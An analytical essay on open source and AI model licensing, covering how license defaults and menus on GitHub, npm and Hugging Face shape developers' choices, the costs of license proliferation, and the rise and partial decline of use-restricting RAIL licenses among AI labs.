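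Vendome and colleagues surveyed Java developers and asked whether GitHub's license menu had affected their decision to license. Three of the 52 respondents said it had caused them to license their project. Another 27 had already planned to do so, 19 had created their projects before the menu existed, two wrote that it had no impact, and one had not wanted a license at the start. Vendome and colleagues concluded that the menu did not influence developers.

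The answers don't support such a firm conclusion. Without the 19 who never saw the menu, the result is three out of 33, or about 9 percent, and with a sample that small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 24 percent. The survey also left out anyone who picked MIT from the menu on the first day and kept it, and anyone who saw the menu, left it on "None" and never added a license, so the omissions don't all bias the result in the same direction.

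People may also underreport this kind of influence unintentionally. A developer who had vaguely intended to add a license, and finally did so because they saw the menu, could honestly say they had already planned to.

A small effect would fit both sources. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the menu raised the share of new projects with a license from 15 to 17 percent. That increase would appear as a clear step on a graph of millions of repositories. But only two of every 17 licensed projects, or 12 percent, would have a license because of the menu, so a survey of 33 developers would be expected to find about four who credited it. GitHub did not publish the exact size of the jump.

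### Whether people license, and which license they pick

The survey question was only about whether the menu made people add a license at all, so it had no suitable answer for a developer whom the menu had nudged from BSD to MIT.

GitHub's figures suggest that developers' choice of licenses changed little. Use of the three featured licenses rose quickly in mid-2013, but otherwise their relative shares stayed steady over six years. By 2015, MIT accounted for 44.69 percent of licensed projects, GPL version 2 for 12.96 percent, Apache for 11.19 percent and GPL version 3 for 8.88 percent. Permissive licenses were already well ahead in Williamson's study, before the menu existed.

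There are hints that featuring a license slightly increased its use. The menu included the Unlicense, a little-known license that gives up all copyright in the code. Bendiken (2013) reported in *GitHub embraces the Unlicense*, a post on the license's own mailing list, that 58 new repositories had adopted it through the menu within about a day. Two years later it was on 1.87 percent of licensed projects, ahead of a common version of the BSD license. Choose a License also featured version 2 of the GPL, which was more common on GitHub than version 3. In the package registries studied by Wu, Bao and colleagues in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Open Source License Usage*, version 3 was far more common. Much of this difference could also come from older projects that chose version 2 before version 3 existed.

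The clearest example of a preselected license comes from npm, the registry where JavaScript programmers publish packages. Its setup command, `npm init`, creates a file describing the new package and sets the license to ISC unless the developer changes it, according to the copy of npm's manual on manpagez. ISC is a short permissive license, much like MIT. Wu and colleagues collected data on npm and four other registries up to the end of 2022. The license shares in the table are percentages of the releases that name a standard license.

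| Registry | Releases with no identifiable license | Most common license | Second most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven (Java) | 56.38% | Apache 59.42% | MIT 23.78% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 13.80% | MIT 60.27% | ISC 18.66% |
| PyPI (Python) | 15.41% | MIT 54.64% | Apache 20.03% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 34.61% | MIT 70.51% | Apache 18.25% |
| Cargo (Rust) | 2.73% | MIT 51.22% | Apache 36.10% |

ISC isn't among the top five licenses on any of the other registries, so its share there is at most about 2 percent. If JavaScript programmers would otherwise have used it as rarely as everyone else, preselection raised its share by roughly 17 percentage points. That is less than the average effect in the psychology studies, but of the same order of magnitude. The estimate is crude, because the table counts every release of a package separately and programmers may also copy ISC from well-known npm packages.

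Even so, about four in five npm releases with a standard license use one other than ISC, and MIT is three times as common as ISC. Developers who kept ISC also gave up very little, because it permits almost exactly what MIT permits. Many more developers would probably replace a preselected license that banned some uses of the code.

The first column shows the effect that requiring license information can have. Maven doesn't require it in a package's description file, and more than half of its releases have none that the researchers could identify, although some state their terms elsewhere. Almost all releases on Cargo, which Wu and colleagues say strongly emphasizes choosing a standard license, have license information. More than a quarter of Cargo releases carry more than one license, and nearly all of those pair MIT with Apache. Rust programmers seem to follow this custom without needing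 a default.

### Hugging Face's license field

On Hugging Face, a model's page comes from its README, which starts with a block of metadata. According to the Hugging Face *Hub documentation*, uploaders can fill in this block through a form on the site, by editing the file by hand, or with a Python library. The site displays the license named there and lets users filter models by it, but uploaders can leave the license out.

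Entering "apache-2.0" in Hugging Face's license field only labels the model, and the developer must add the license text separately. GitHub's license menu puts the full text into the project. Adding only a label makes the choice quicker, and it helps explain why so many tagged models have no license file.

The tags also favor licenses that are already common. A developer with custom terms can use the tag "other". In the forum thread *Licenses of type "other" in the models of the Hub*, a user asked how to find the license behind this tag, and someone replied that the team was thinking of improving it. The metadata now has extra fields for a custom license's name and a link to its text. Llama 2 doesn't need them because it has its own tag, as Ashish08 pointed out in *Add more precise license metadata (UI will be cleaner!)*, a proposal to tidy up a model's page. Meta's license, with its usage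 policy, is therefore about as easy to select as MIT. A small lab that writes a new safety condition has to fill in more fields, and users who filter by license can't easily find its model.

RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face*, a 2026 scan of about 2.9 million models, found that almost 70 percent were unlicensed. More than two thirds of the licensed models had a license approved by the Open Source Initiative. Apache was about two and a half times as common as MIT, which came second. The next largest family was OpenRAIL, the RAIL licenses that allow commercial use but ban certain harmful uses.

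The scan did not check whether the tags were accurate. RedMonk notes that some models carry an Apache tag even though their developers built them with Llama and had no right to offer them under Apache. Some Kimi and Mistral models use a "Modified MIT License", which is neither MIT nor open source. The open-source total excludes those models when they are tagged "other", as they usually are, but it may include some that were tagged differently.

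MIT is the most common license on GitHub and Apache is the most common on Hugging Face, although both sites offer both. The difference probably comes from the models that people start with. Most Qwen models use Apache, for example, and someone who fine-tunes one has an obvious reason to keep that license, so the platform's menu has little effect on their choice.

A prompt on the website also wouldn't reach developers who upload models through the Python library. Many of the unlicensed models are probably test runs or intermediate versions that a training script uploaded automatically. A setting in the library could reach these uploads. Hugging Face could, for instance, have the library copy the license tag of the model that the developer started from. That would fill many blank fields, although some developers would then publish under terms they had never looked at.

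### The RAIL license generator

GitHub and Hugging Face offer finished licenses, while the RAIL license generator, a free web tool, lets developers assemble one from ready-made parts. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool and the licenses people made with it. Users first choose whether the license is for research only, proprietary use or open use. They then choose whether it covers a model, source code, an application or some combination. Finally, they select from 25 use restrictions, of which ten are mandatory and 15 are optional. The tool produces a complete license text with its own identification number.

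In the 14 months after the generator opened in March 2024, people used it to create 308 licenses, not counting obvious tests. Research-only licenses were the most common type. More than half of the 308 covered models, and nearly half covered source code. The licensed work included vision models for maritime use, autonomous-driving software and a 3D model from the games company Roblox.

McDuff and colleagues report that about half of the users customized the restrictions. The other half presumably kept the ten mandatory clauses and added nothing, as one would expect when a template already looks finished. Users added more restrictions to models than to source code. Across all the licenses, the most popular clauses banned deception, breaking the law and creating malware, and the least popular concerned activities that risk death or bodily harm. The researchers suggest that such harm is harder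 to imagine from a program that generates text.

Any clause that the tool's designers made mandatory appears in all 308 licenses whatever users thought of it, so its popularity is not evidence of their preferences. The least common clauses are better evidence, because a clause missing from some licenses must have been optional, and many users left it out. Some of those users may not have considered it at all, though, since leaving a box unticked takes no effort.

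Licenses made with the generator were bound to resemble existing RAILs, because McDuff and colleagues took its clauses from an analysis of those RAILs and the tool put ten of the clauses into every new license. This complicates their conclusion that AI developers are converging on a common set of restrictions. Some of the agreement may be real, since other licenses have similar wording, but we can't tell how much from the generator's output.

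The people who used the tool had also already decided they wanted restrictions. The researchers counted almost 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face, so 308 licenses are very weak evidence of what the typical uploader would choose if the same clauses appeared on the upload form.

An experiment could separate users' preferences from the effect of the template. The generator could make all 25 clauses optional and preselect a different random set for each user. If users often removed a clause when it was preselected and rarely added it when it wasn't, that would suggest they didn't want it. The default effect would be the difference between how often users kept a clause when it was preselected and how often they added it when it wasn't.

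## License proliferation and the cost of unfamiliar terms

License proliferation, the growth in the number of different licenses, makes published work harder to understand and combine. An author spends some time drafting a new license or pays a lawyer, but everyone who receives the work then has to read the license. For example, a company that wants to use a model licensed through the RAIL generator has to find out which optional clauses its author selected.

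### Who pays for a new license

Suppose a company wants to build a product on an open-weight model. If the model uses the MIT license, the company's lawyers probably approved that license years ago, and the engineers can go ahead. If the license is new to them, someone has to read it, decide whether the company can accept it, and check that it is compatible with the product's other licenses. The next company has to repeat this work, because companies rarely share legal advice.

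The time needed to read licenses grows in proportion to their number, but the time needed to check pairs of licenses against each other grows faster. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n licenses, so one more license adds n pairs. The table assumes that reading a license takes two hours and checking a pair takes 15 minutes; both figures are invented. The last row uses 83 licenses, the number the OSI had approved according to *Understanding the Usage, Impact, and Adoption of Non-OSI Approved Licenses* (Meloca, Pinto and colleagues, 2018).

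| Licenses | Pairs | Hours of reading | Hours of checking | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 45 | 20 | 11 | 31 |
| 40 | 780 | 80 | 195 | 275 |
| 83 | 3,403 | 166 | 851 | 1,017 |

If every pair of licenses has to be checked for compatibility, going from 10 licenses to 40 raises the number of checks from 45 to 780. Companies do less than this because they only need to check licenses that meet in the same product, and they can treat all the short permissive ones alike. But someone still has to compare a license with unusual conditions against each of the others.

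Unfamiliar terms also lose the developer some users. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a legal review costs a company $3,000. If the new model is worth $20,000 more to the company than the nearest substitute under Apache, the company pays for the review. If it is worth only $1,000 more, the company takes the substitute, and the developer probably never learns why. Unfamiliar terms therefore probably drive away a larger share of a small lab's users than of Meta's, because so many people want Llama that many lawyers have already read its license.

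### The Open Source Initiative's attempt to cut the number

According to the Open Source Initiative's *The License Proliferation Project* (2006), the OSI at first invited anyone who found the existing licenses unsuitable to submit a new one. It received hundreds of submissions and approved about 60. Many of the approved licenses were legally incompatible with one another, so programmers could extend one project but not combine it with another. Some licenses had no active projects left.

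In 2004, some of the OSI's constituents asked it to clear out unused licenses. The next year its board declared that proliferation had become "a significant barrier to open-source deployment", as eWeek reported, and decided that new licenses had to be clear and reusable and could not duplicate existing ones.

A committee of mostly lawyers then studied the licenses that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) had already approved. The OSI's *Report of License Proliferation Committee and draft FAQ* (2006) explains that people meant different things by "proliferation". Individuals and small companies complained that they had too many licenses to choose from. Larger companies complained that some licenses don't combine well, and that products with many licenses take a long time to review because each license has to be read. The committee sorted 58 licenses into groups.

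| Group | Licenses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Popular, or with a strong community | 9 | MIT |
| Special purpose | 3 | NASA's license |
| Redundant with a more popular license | 9 | Fair License |
| Specific to the author, so nobody else can reuse it | 24 | Nokia Open Source License |
| Miscellaneous | 5 | Artistic License |
| Superseded by a newer version | 4 | Mozilla Public License 1.0 |
| Retired by its author | 4 | Intel Open Source License |

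More than 40 percent of the licenses were useful only to the organizations that wrote them. The committee hoped newcomers would start with the popular group. It also backed a web "wizard" that volunteers at two California universities were building to show people the existing licenses closest to what they wanted.

The committee began with tiers called "recommended" and "non-recommended" but dropped them. According to the report, such judgments were a matter for the OSI's board. But John Cowan, a committee member, recalled that nobody else was willing to call a license bad (reproduced in Smith 2012, *license committee*). Even the milder word "redundant" caused offense. In *BSD-like licenses and the OSI approval process*, a mailing-list message, the author of the Academic Free License protested that his license was the twelfth most used open source license in the world. He also alleged that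 one license was placed in the popular group because one of its authors sat on the committee.

The OSI approved roughly seven licenses a year before the report and only about two a year between 2006 and 2018. The report may not have caused the drop, since submissions had dried up before it came out. According to the *OSI Board Meeting Minutes, April 12, 2006*, board member Russ Nelson told colleagues that the public now seemed to know new licenses weren't wanted. Smith, who had also sat on the committee, couldn't say in 2012 whether its report had made a difference.

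The effort to retire existing licenses mostly failed. Smith knew of few that had been retired since 2006. The popular group also went out of date, because the OSI had no procedure for updating it. In a message included in Rosen's *notes on a systematic approach to "popular" licenses* (2017), Luis Villa, a lawyer who had looked into replacing the list, pointed out that it still included an old version of the Mozilla license and left out version 3 of the GPL. Villa had also given up on the wizard, because one that gives opinions annoys people and one that doesn't leaves newcomers to do most of the research. He thought GitHub might have based its license menu on an OSI short list if a current one had existed.

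The OSI controls only which licenses it approves. At the April 2006 meeting, a board member worried that some license authors were skipping the review and calling their licenses open source anyway.

### Licenses without approval

To measure how common non-approved licenses had become, Meloca and colleagues collected 657,811 packages, in 4,367,440 versions, from npm, RubyGems and CRAN (the registry for the R language) and sorted every license entry by hand. They report that non-approved licenses make up 21.51 percent of license usage, although the breakdown gives a different impression.

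| What the license field contained | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An OSI-approved license | 3,429,199 | 78.49% |
| Nothing, or "none" | 796,804 | 18.24% |
| An incomplete name, such as "bsd" with no version | 81,514 | 1.87% |
| A recognized license that the OSI hasn't approved | 37,065 | 0.85% |
| Something unidentifiable | 16,151 | 0.37% |
| A statement that the author keeps all rights | 8,291 | 0.19% |

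The 21.51 percent covers every row below the first, so most of it is packages with no license. Fewer than 1 percent of entries listed an established license without OSI approval, such as Creative Commons Zero or the WTFPL, a joke license that lets people do whatever they want.

The researchers then wrote to 385 npm publishers whose packages had non-approved terms, and 76 replied. Twenty-six didn't care about the specific terms, including one who had picked the WTFPL because "I really don't care about who and how use my modules". Another 17 had naively thought their choice was appropriate. Six found their license simpler, four found it more open, and five were publishing things other than software. These answers give little sign that developers accepted the drawbacks of unusual terms to achieve something with them.

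Twelve respondents recognized that a non-approved license might limit adoption. One wrote that people are less likely to contribute under a license they have never heard of and may be wary of using the software. Another pointed out that machines can't recognize such a license, so the software may drop out of search results.

Meloca and colleagues also compared each version's license with that of the next version. On npm and RubyGems together, they counted 26,781 moves to an approved license and 9,785 away from one. About 64 percent of the moves to approved licenses came from packages that previously had no license, and another 20 percent completed an incomplete license name. Moves between approved licenses and recognized but unapproved ones were nearly even, with 2,771 toward approval and 2,634 away from it.

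However, those two counts come from very different totals. On npm, about 7.7 percent of versions under a recognized but unapproved license were followed by a version under an approved one, while only 0.08 percent of approved versions went the other way. Developers seem to leave unusual licenses quickly, and new ones take their place at about the same rate.

### How well developers understand the terms

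In the same survey, 43 percent of respondents said they didn't know the implications of using a non-approved license. Just under half rarely or never checked whether their license was compatible with those of the software they depended on. These respondents are probably less careful than most developers, since the researchers selected people who had published under non-approved terms.

In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 592 public discussions about licenses from GitHub projects that use language models and from the Hugging Face pages of the models and datasets behind them. Of these discussions, 84 percent were about adding or updating a license. Questions about a license made up 21.1 percent of the discussions on model pages, compared with 3.6 percent on GitHub, which suggests that people find model licenses harder to understand.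 Developers closed 61 percent of the GitHub discussions within a day, but half of those on model pages were still open after two years, so a user who asks what an unfamiliar model license allows may never find out.

Licenses are even harder to deal with in combination. Wang and colleagues found at least one license conflict in 52 percent of the supply chains they traced, but that figure overstates the legal problems because they counted a conflict wherever the later license was more permissive on some point than the earlier one. They found real violations this way, but they also flagged MIT paired with Apache, which programmers routinely combine.

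The researchers also tested whether software could read the licenses. The best existing tool scored 76 out of 100 at extracting the terms of ordinary open source licenses and 81 on AI licenses. A system they built from language models scored 88 and 89. Newer models would presumably do better, so reading an unfamiliar license is likely to take less work, though someone at the company still has to decide whether to accept the terms.

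### Custom terms on AI models

Jewitt and colleagues collected 765 license labels, which suggests that proliferation has reached AI, although not every label is a different license because misspellings count as separate labels. Almost two thirds of the labels matched no known license, but excluding every chain from dataset to model to application that contained one of these labels removed only 12.2 percent of the chains. Most of the unusual labels are evidently on work that few others build on.

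Some new licenses borrow the names of established ones. Certain Kimi and Mistral models use a "Modified MIT License," a name that may win their developers some of the trust programmers have in the MIT License. This borrowing also makes the MIT name less useful to everyone else, because users who see it now have to check for added terms.

An unfamiliar license may also need rereading. Toscano notes that the DeepSeek and Grok licenses include acceptable-use policies, often on a separate web page, that the model developer can change later. Richard Fontana, the Red Hat lawyer who reviewed GitHub's menu, told TechTarget for *A legal minefield* that unfamiliarity, an emphasis on restriction and unclear drafting together create a legal risk that real open source licenses don't have.

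The restrictions are less varied than the number of licenses suggests. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, took 77 clauses from seven licenses, including those of Llama 2 and the language model BLOOM, and reduced them to 22 distinct restrictions. Almost all the licenses had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some restricted medical or military uses.

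In their 2025 paper on the license generator, McDuff and colleagues measured the overlap in wording between licenses by splitting each license's restrictions into pairs of consecutive words and calculating the proportion of pairs that two licenses had in common. Some licenses were almost identical, and most shared at least 10 percent of their word pairs with at least one other. Ten percent is a small overlap, since any two legal texts in English will share some word pairs.

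Reading one license saves a lawyer very little work on the next when similar clauses are worded differently. BLOOM's license bans using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", while Llama's policy bans harassment, threats and bullying. The policy that Google attached to its Gemma models, before it moved to Apache 2.0, also banned harassment, along with content that encourages hatred. A company that generates blunt reviews of its competitors' products might reasonably worry about the word "disparage" in BLOOM's license and find nothing like it in Llama's policy.

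### Standard clauses with a limited choice

Developers can have good reasons for wanting custom terms. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four researchers who had released AI projects under responsible AI licenses. One said that Apache wasn't specific to machine learning. A roboticist wanted to forbid the destruction of people or property, which ordinary software licenses don't mention. The 2024 paper also gives the example of an error-prone translation system, which may be harmless in recreational use but dangerous for medical documents. The developer knows about that weakness and can write a condition for it long before a legislature could.

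One of the same interviewees said that licensing was outside the team's expertise and would have taken resources they didn't have. Another had left an existing license unmodified because people would struggle to tell the versions apart.

McDuff and colleagues propose "standardized customization", in which every license shares a core of fixed clauses and developers add others from a list. The RAIL generator works this way. Its 15 optional clauses allow 32,768 combinations, but a lawyer who has read all 25 fixed and optional clauses has read the restrictions in every possible license. Standard clauses also make it simpler to combine models. The combined product has to respect both models' use restrictions, and a program can merge the two lists without anyone comparing the license texts. This approach only works if developers use the same wording, and the largest labs have written their own.

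The engineering association IEEE has published a standard on responsible AI licensing that could supply common wording. There seems to be no public count of the models that use it. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues mentioned it only as a possible way to make licenses more consistent.

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open source projects, has standardized permissions instead. Its OpenMDW license covers everything in a model release, including weights, code, documentation and data, and users only have to keep the license text and notices. It places no limits on how people use the model or its outputs. Dolan (2026) explains in *For Approval* that academic researchers had found it complicated to work out which license belonged on which part of a release. In *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1*, the American lab Arcee AI gives a similar reason for leaving Apache, which it says was not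 written with weights or data in mind.

*OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), published on the license's own website, reports 48 groups of model releases under OpenMDW from 12 publishers by the end of August 2026. The chipmaker NVIDIA accounted for 30 of them, and the other 11 publishers for 18. The count excludes third-party copies and conversions, which makes it a fairer measure than a count of repositories, but it is still small for a license in its second year. NVIDIA has promised to use OpenMDW for future releases in four of its model families (Linux Foundation, 2026), so the total should grow even if no other publisher joins. Meta helped draft OpenMDW, according to the Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License*, but publishes Llama under its own license.

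OpenMDW is another license to read. The OSI now requires anyone who submits a new license to name the gap it fills, and Dolan submitted version 1.1 in August 2026. Much of the debate on the OSI's mailing list was about a clause that ends a user's rights if the user sues anyone for copyright infringement over the model. A publisher that used an OpenMDW model and then sued because its books were in the training data would lose permission to use the model. Dolan defended the clause by pointing to a comparable provision in an OSI-approved license from OCLC, a library organization. The 2006 committee had classified OCLC's license as one that nobody else could reuse.

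In late August, participants in the thread under Dolan's submission were still arguing about whether a license must also protect "software freedom", a term that Villa complained the OSI had never defined. Two other AI licenses were under review at the same time. A company that accepts only OSI-approved licenses would have to wait for the decision or pay its own lawyers to read OpenMDW.

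## Use restrictions in AI model licenses since 2022

Responsible AI licenses (RAILs), unlike OpenMDW, limit what people can do with a model, and for a time they spread much faster. Between September 2022 and January 2024, their share of the licensed models on Hugging Face rose from 1 percent to 24 percent. By May 2025 it had fallen to about 12 percent, and several labs that once banned certain uses of their models no longer do so for newer ones.

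### How a responsible AI license works

A Responsible AI License (RAIL) broadly permits people to use, change and share a model but bans certain uses. Anyone who passes the model on has to include those bans in their own terms.

Suppose a software company downloads BLOOM, a multilingual language model released under a RAIL in 2022, trains it further on its own customer-service records, and sells the result. The license allows this, and the company can set its own price and add its own terms. But the license forbids using the model to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The company must include that ban in its contracts, and a police department that buys the product must follow it. Unlike a copyleft license, the RAIL requires the company to pass on only the list of banned uses.

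Most of the restrictions on these lists are flat prohibitions, though a few have exceptions. For example, some licenses forbid medical advice from an unaccredited system unless a medical professional oversees it.

The idea of putting use restrictions in AI licenses dates from 2018. Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and six colleagues presented it to researchers in 2022 as a complement to the voluntary guidelines on responsible AI. Model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits, provide no means of enforcement. Laws could, but legislators work slowly. A research team that couldn't afford custom legal work often had to choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it at all.

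BLOOM was an early large-scale trial of use restrictions. It came from BigScience, a project of more than 1,000 volunteers and researchers coordinated by Hugging Face. In the license's preamble, which *Stronger Together* (2023) reprints, BigScience explains that Apache 2.0 had applied to resources used in developing the model. It changed the conditions for the model itself to promote responsible use as well as open access, and based some of the restrictions on the limitations described in BLOOM's model cards.

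### Why four developers chose one

For their 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had all released their projects in the previous two years. The projects included language and code models, robotics software and computer vision software.

Interviewees commonly described a conflict between wanting to release their work openly and worrying about what people would do with it. One cited "concerns within the community and internal values about uses of the model". Another felt that existing open source licenses didn't quite match the project's mission. In the published answers, no one mentions a customer or regulator asking for restrictions, so these developers seem to have acted mainly on conviction.

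The participants were less well equipped to turn that conviction into legal text. More than one had started by looking through existing open source licenses for something suitable. One interviewee, who was both an entrepreneur and a researcher, said that licensing was outside the team's expertise, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to universities. Participants mentioned tick-box questionnaires and wanted a template, and the RAIL generator is more or less what they described.

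Four people can't represent everyone who uses these licenses, and none of the four had considered a RAIL and rejected it. The interviewers also asked what the restrictions would achieve, but the paper has much more on motives than on expected effects. McDuff, Contractor and one other author had helped write the 2022 proposal and presumably wanted the licenses to succeed. The paper's license counts are easier to trust than its interviews because anyone can repeat the counts using Hugging Face's public data.

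### The count on Hugging Face

The first three rows of the table come from the 2024 study, and the last comes from the 2025 follow-up by McDuff and colleagues. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published percentages, so they are rough, especially the first.

| Date | Models with a license | Models under a RAIL | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | about 21,000 | 209 | 1% |
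| January 2023 | about 40,000 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 174,163 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| May 2025 | almost 650,000 | about 78,000 | 12.1% |

Between the last two rows, the number of models under a RAIL nearly doubled, but their share halved because the total number of licensed models nearly quadrupled. The number under a RAIL grew by roughly 37,000 both in the year to January 2024 and in the following 16 months. That was about 28 percent of the increase in licensed models in the first period and about 8 percent in the second.

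The two studies define the category differently. The 2024 study counted only the RAIL family and listed 3,566 models under Llama 2's license separately, although that license also restricts uses. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues did not distinguish RAILs from other licenses with use restrictions. If the 12.1 percent follows that wider definition, the comparable figure for January 2024 is 45,266 models, or 26 percent, and the share fell slightly more than it appears to have.

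The 12.1 percent may still leave out some company licenses, and the other figures give some reason to suspect it does.

| License group | January 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apache and MIT (the 2025 figure adds BSD and GPL) | 55.6% | 61.5% |
| RAILs | 24.0% | 12.1% |
| Everything else | 20.4% | 26.4% |

RAILs lost about 12 percentage points, and the open source licenses gained at most six. The remaining group, which includes Creative Commons, grew by at least six points even though BSD and GPL were no longer counted in it. If that group includes models under the Llama and Gemma licenses, some of the share that RAILs lost went to other licenses that also ban certain uses. The share of models with any use restriction may therefore have fallen much less than the RAIL family's share, which clearly halved.

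### What Stable Diffusion contributed

Most of the early growth in the number of models under Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) probably came from very few decisions. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was released under a RAIL in August 2022. Anyone who trained it further and shared the result had to keep the license's use restrictions. If a thousand hobbyists each uploaded their own version, the count would rise by a thousand, but only Stable Diffusion's developers would have chosen the terms.

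McDuff and colleagues found that text-to-image models were the most common type under licenses with use restrictions, which they attribute to Stable Diffusion. The count was 209 in September 2022, shortly after that model's release, and had risen almost twentyfold by the following January.

RAILs also look less popular when measured by downloads. In January 2024 they were the second most common type of license by number of models but fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons. About 3.2 times as many models were under RAILs as under Creative Commons licenses, so the average RAIL model had less than a third as many downloads as the average Creative Commons model. Many of the RAIL models were presumably small variants that few people besides their makers wanted.

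Inheritance may also explain why the RAIL share later fell. By 2025, developers could build on several prominent families of language models whose licenses had no use restrictions, including Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi. Developers who fine-tuned these models had no restrictions to pass on. As more new uploads descended from such families, the RAIL share would have dropped even if image-model developers had behaved as before.

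The license hasn't disappeared, though. OpenRAIL was still the third most common family in the 2026 scan by RedMonk.

Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL to an open source license and then back to a RAIL, according to the 2025 paper by McDuff and colleagues. They interpret reversals like this as a sign that developers think about misuse but are unsure about clauses that nobody has standardized or tested in court.

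### Labs that dropped use restrictions

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in the United States, had one of the most elaborate licensing schemes. Legal, ethics and research staff at Ai2 wrote its ImpACT licenses together. Ai2 rated each dataset or model as low, medium or high risk, and the licenses for all three levels banned certain uses. People could share a low-risk model and anything they built from it. They could share only what they built from a medium-risk model, and could share neither a high-risk model nor anything built from it. Ai2 asked people to fill in a short public report on each derivative. If someone broke the use restrictions and didn't fix the problem within 30 days, Ai2 could post a notice saying so on its website.

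Ai2 planned to first use these licenses in its OLMo language model project, and in August 2023 it applied one to Dolma, OLMo's training dataset. But in February 2024 it released the model's code and weights under Apache 2.0, as VentureBeat reported. Two months later, Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, a data license that requires little more than attribution.

Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) attributes the change to feedback from researchers. They had been using Dolma in ways Ai2 hadn't expected, such as predicting what data closed models were trained on, and Ai2 decided that they needed a more flexible license. It also repeated its commitment to responsible AI development. The ImpACT terms had counted any model trained on the data as a derivative, so an outside team that published a model trained on Dolma would have had to pass on the restrictions. McDuff and colleagues write that the switch enabled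 Ai2 to release the OLMo models under Apache, but the first OLMo model came out before the switch. The change probably mattered more to outside teams than to Ai2.

DeepSeek dropped its use restrictions faster. It released its V3 model in December 2024 under a license with use restrictions, then released its R1 model under the MIT license on January 20, 2025. Under the heading "License Update!", DeepSeek (2025) cited "clear open access" and invited people to train other models on R1's outputs, but didn't mention removing the restrictions. In March the company released an improved V3, also under MIT. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) reports that the company didn't announce the release and that Willison was the first to notice it.

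Google kept its restrictions for longer. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still cover the earlier Gemma models, incorporate a separate prohibited-use policy. Anyone who shares one of these models, or sells access to it, has to make the restrictions an enforceable part of their own agreement. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes someone is breaking the terms. Google could hardly do this to a copy on someone else's computer, but a cautious lawyer would still have to consider the clause.

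Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 on April 2, 2026. Google's announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), lists three benefits: autonomy, which covers freedom to modify the models; control, which covers the ability to run them privately; and clarity, the only one mainly about the license. Google points to Apache's "well-understood terms" and says developers can now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service", presumably referring to its own earlier terms. The announcement doesn't discuss misuse or what, if anything, replaces the prohibited-use policy.

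Meta has recently varied its release terms. Its Llama licenses included a usage policy. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without downloadable weights, and Fortune (2026) described the model as primarily an in-house tool for now. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the "clean" license as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old".

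Then in October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, under its own Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes this license only by its "limited commercial terms", which allow many developers to use the model for free. It doesn't state whether the license bans particular uses. Its safety discussion covers extra training and the evaluations Meta ran before release.

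### Why the labs changed their terms

One possibility is that labs copy the terms of leading models, as SourceForge administrators copied larger projects. DeepSeek's R1 came out under MIT in January 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss models under Apache that August, and Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer under Apache in 2026. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, note that OpenAI had long opposed releasing its leading models openly, so its choice of a standard license may have influenced other labs. But a lab might also adopt Apache to avoid losing users to a rival, and with so few labs, the order of the releases can't distinguish this motive from copying.

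Competition explains more of the details. Linåker and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on why the company released Llama, saying "the more people who are using it, the more the flywheel will spin". Terms that deter developers work against that aim, particularly once Chinese labs offer strong models under MIT or Apache licenses. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Zuckerberg had complained that American developers were at a disadvantage to Chinese rivals, and that Meta's return to open releases might be an attempt to regain momentum. Competition is also consistent with Meta's choice of Apache for the smaller model, which has many substitutes, and custom terms for the one it calls the most capable from the United States.

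DeepSeek fits this pattern less well. It reported that R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's o1, one of the best models at the time, yet released it under one of the most permissive licenses available. Few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek, so it may have had more to gain from R1 being widely used than from controlling how people used it, but it hasn't given this as its reason.

It is also unclear how many users the restrictions deterred. By the time Gemma 4 came out, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, almost all under the old terms, so those terms evidently didn't prevent wide use. But these totals don't measure how many companies chose Qwen after reading the prohibited-use policy, and Google may well have heard from some of them.

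Competition matters partly because of legal caution, since a company's lawyers often prefer the simpler license. Legal caution can also lead other developers to avoid a model entirely. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Japanese language models whose developers used only openly licensed models to prepare their training data. They wanted to use FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value, but its creators had used a Llama model to help select the pages.

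Liu and colleagues therefore rebuilt the collection. They had Qwen3-32B, which has an Apache license, rate the same 450,000 documents that the Llama model had rated. They then trained a small classifier on the ratings and ran it over all 24.5 billion documents in the original source, which took 128 GPUs about a day and a half. They were worried about Llama's naming rules and size limit rather than its banned uses, but their policy of accepting only open source licenses would also rule out a RAIL model.

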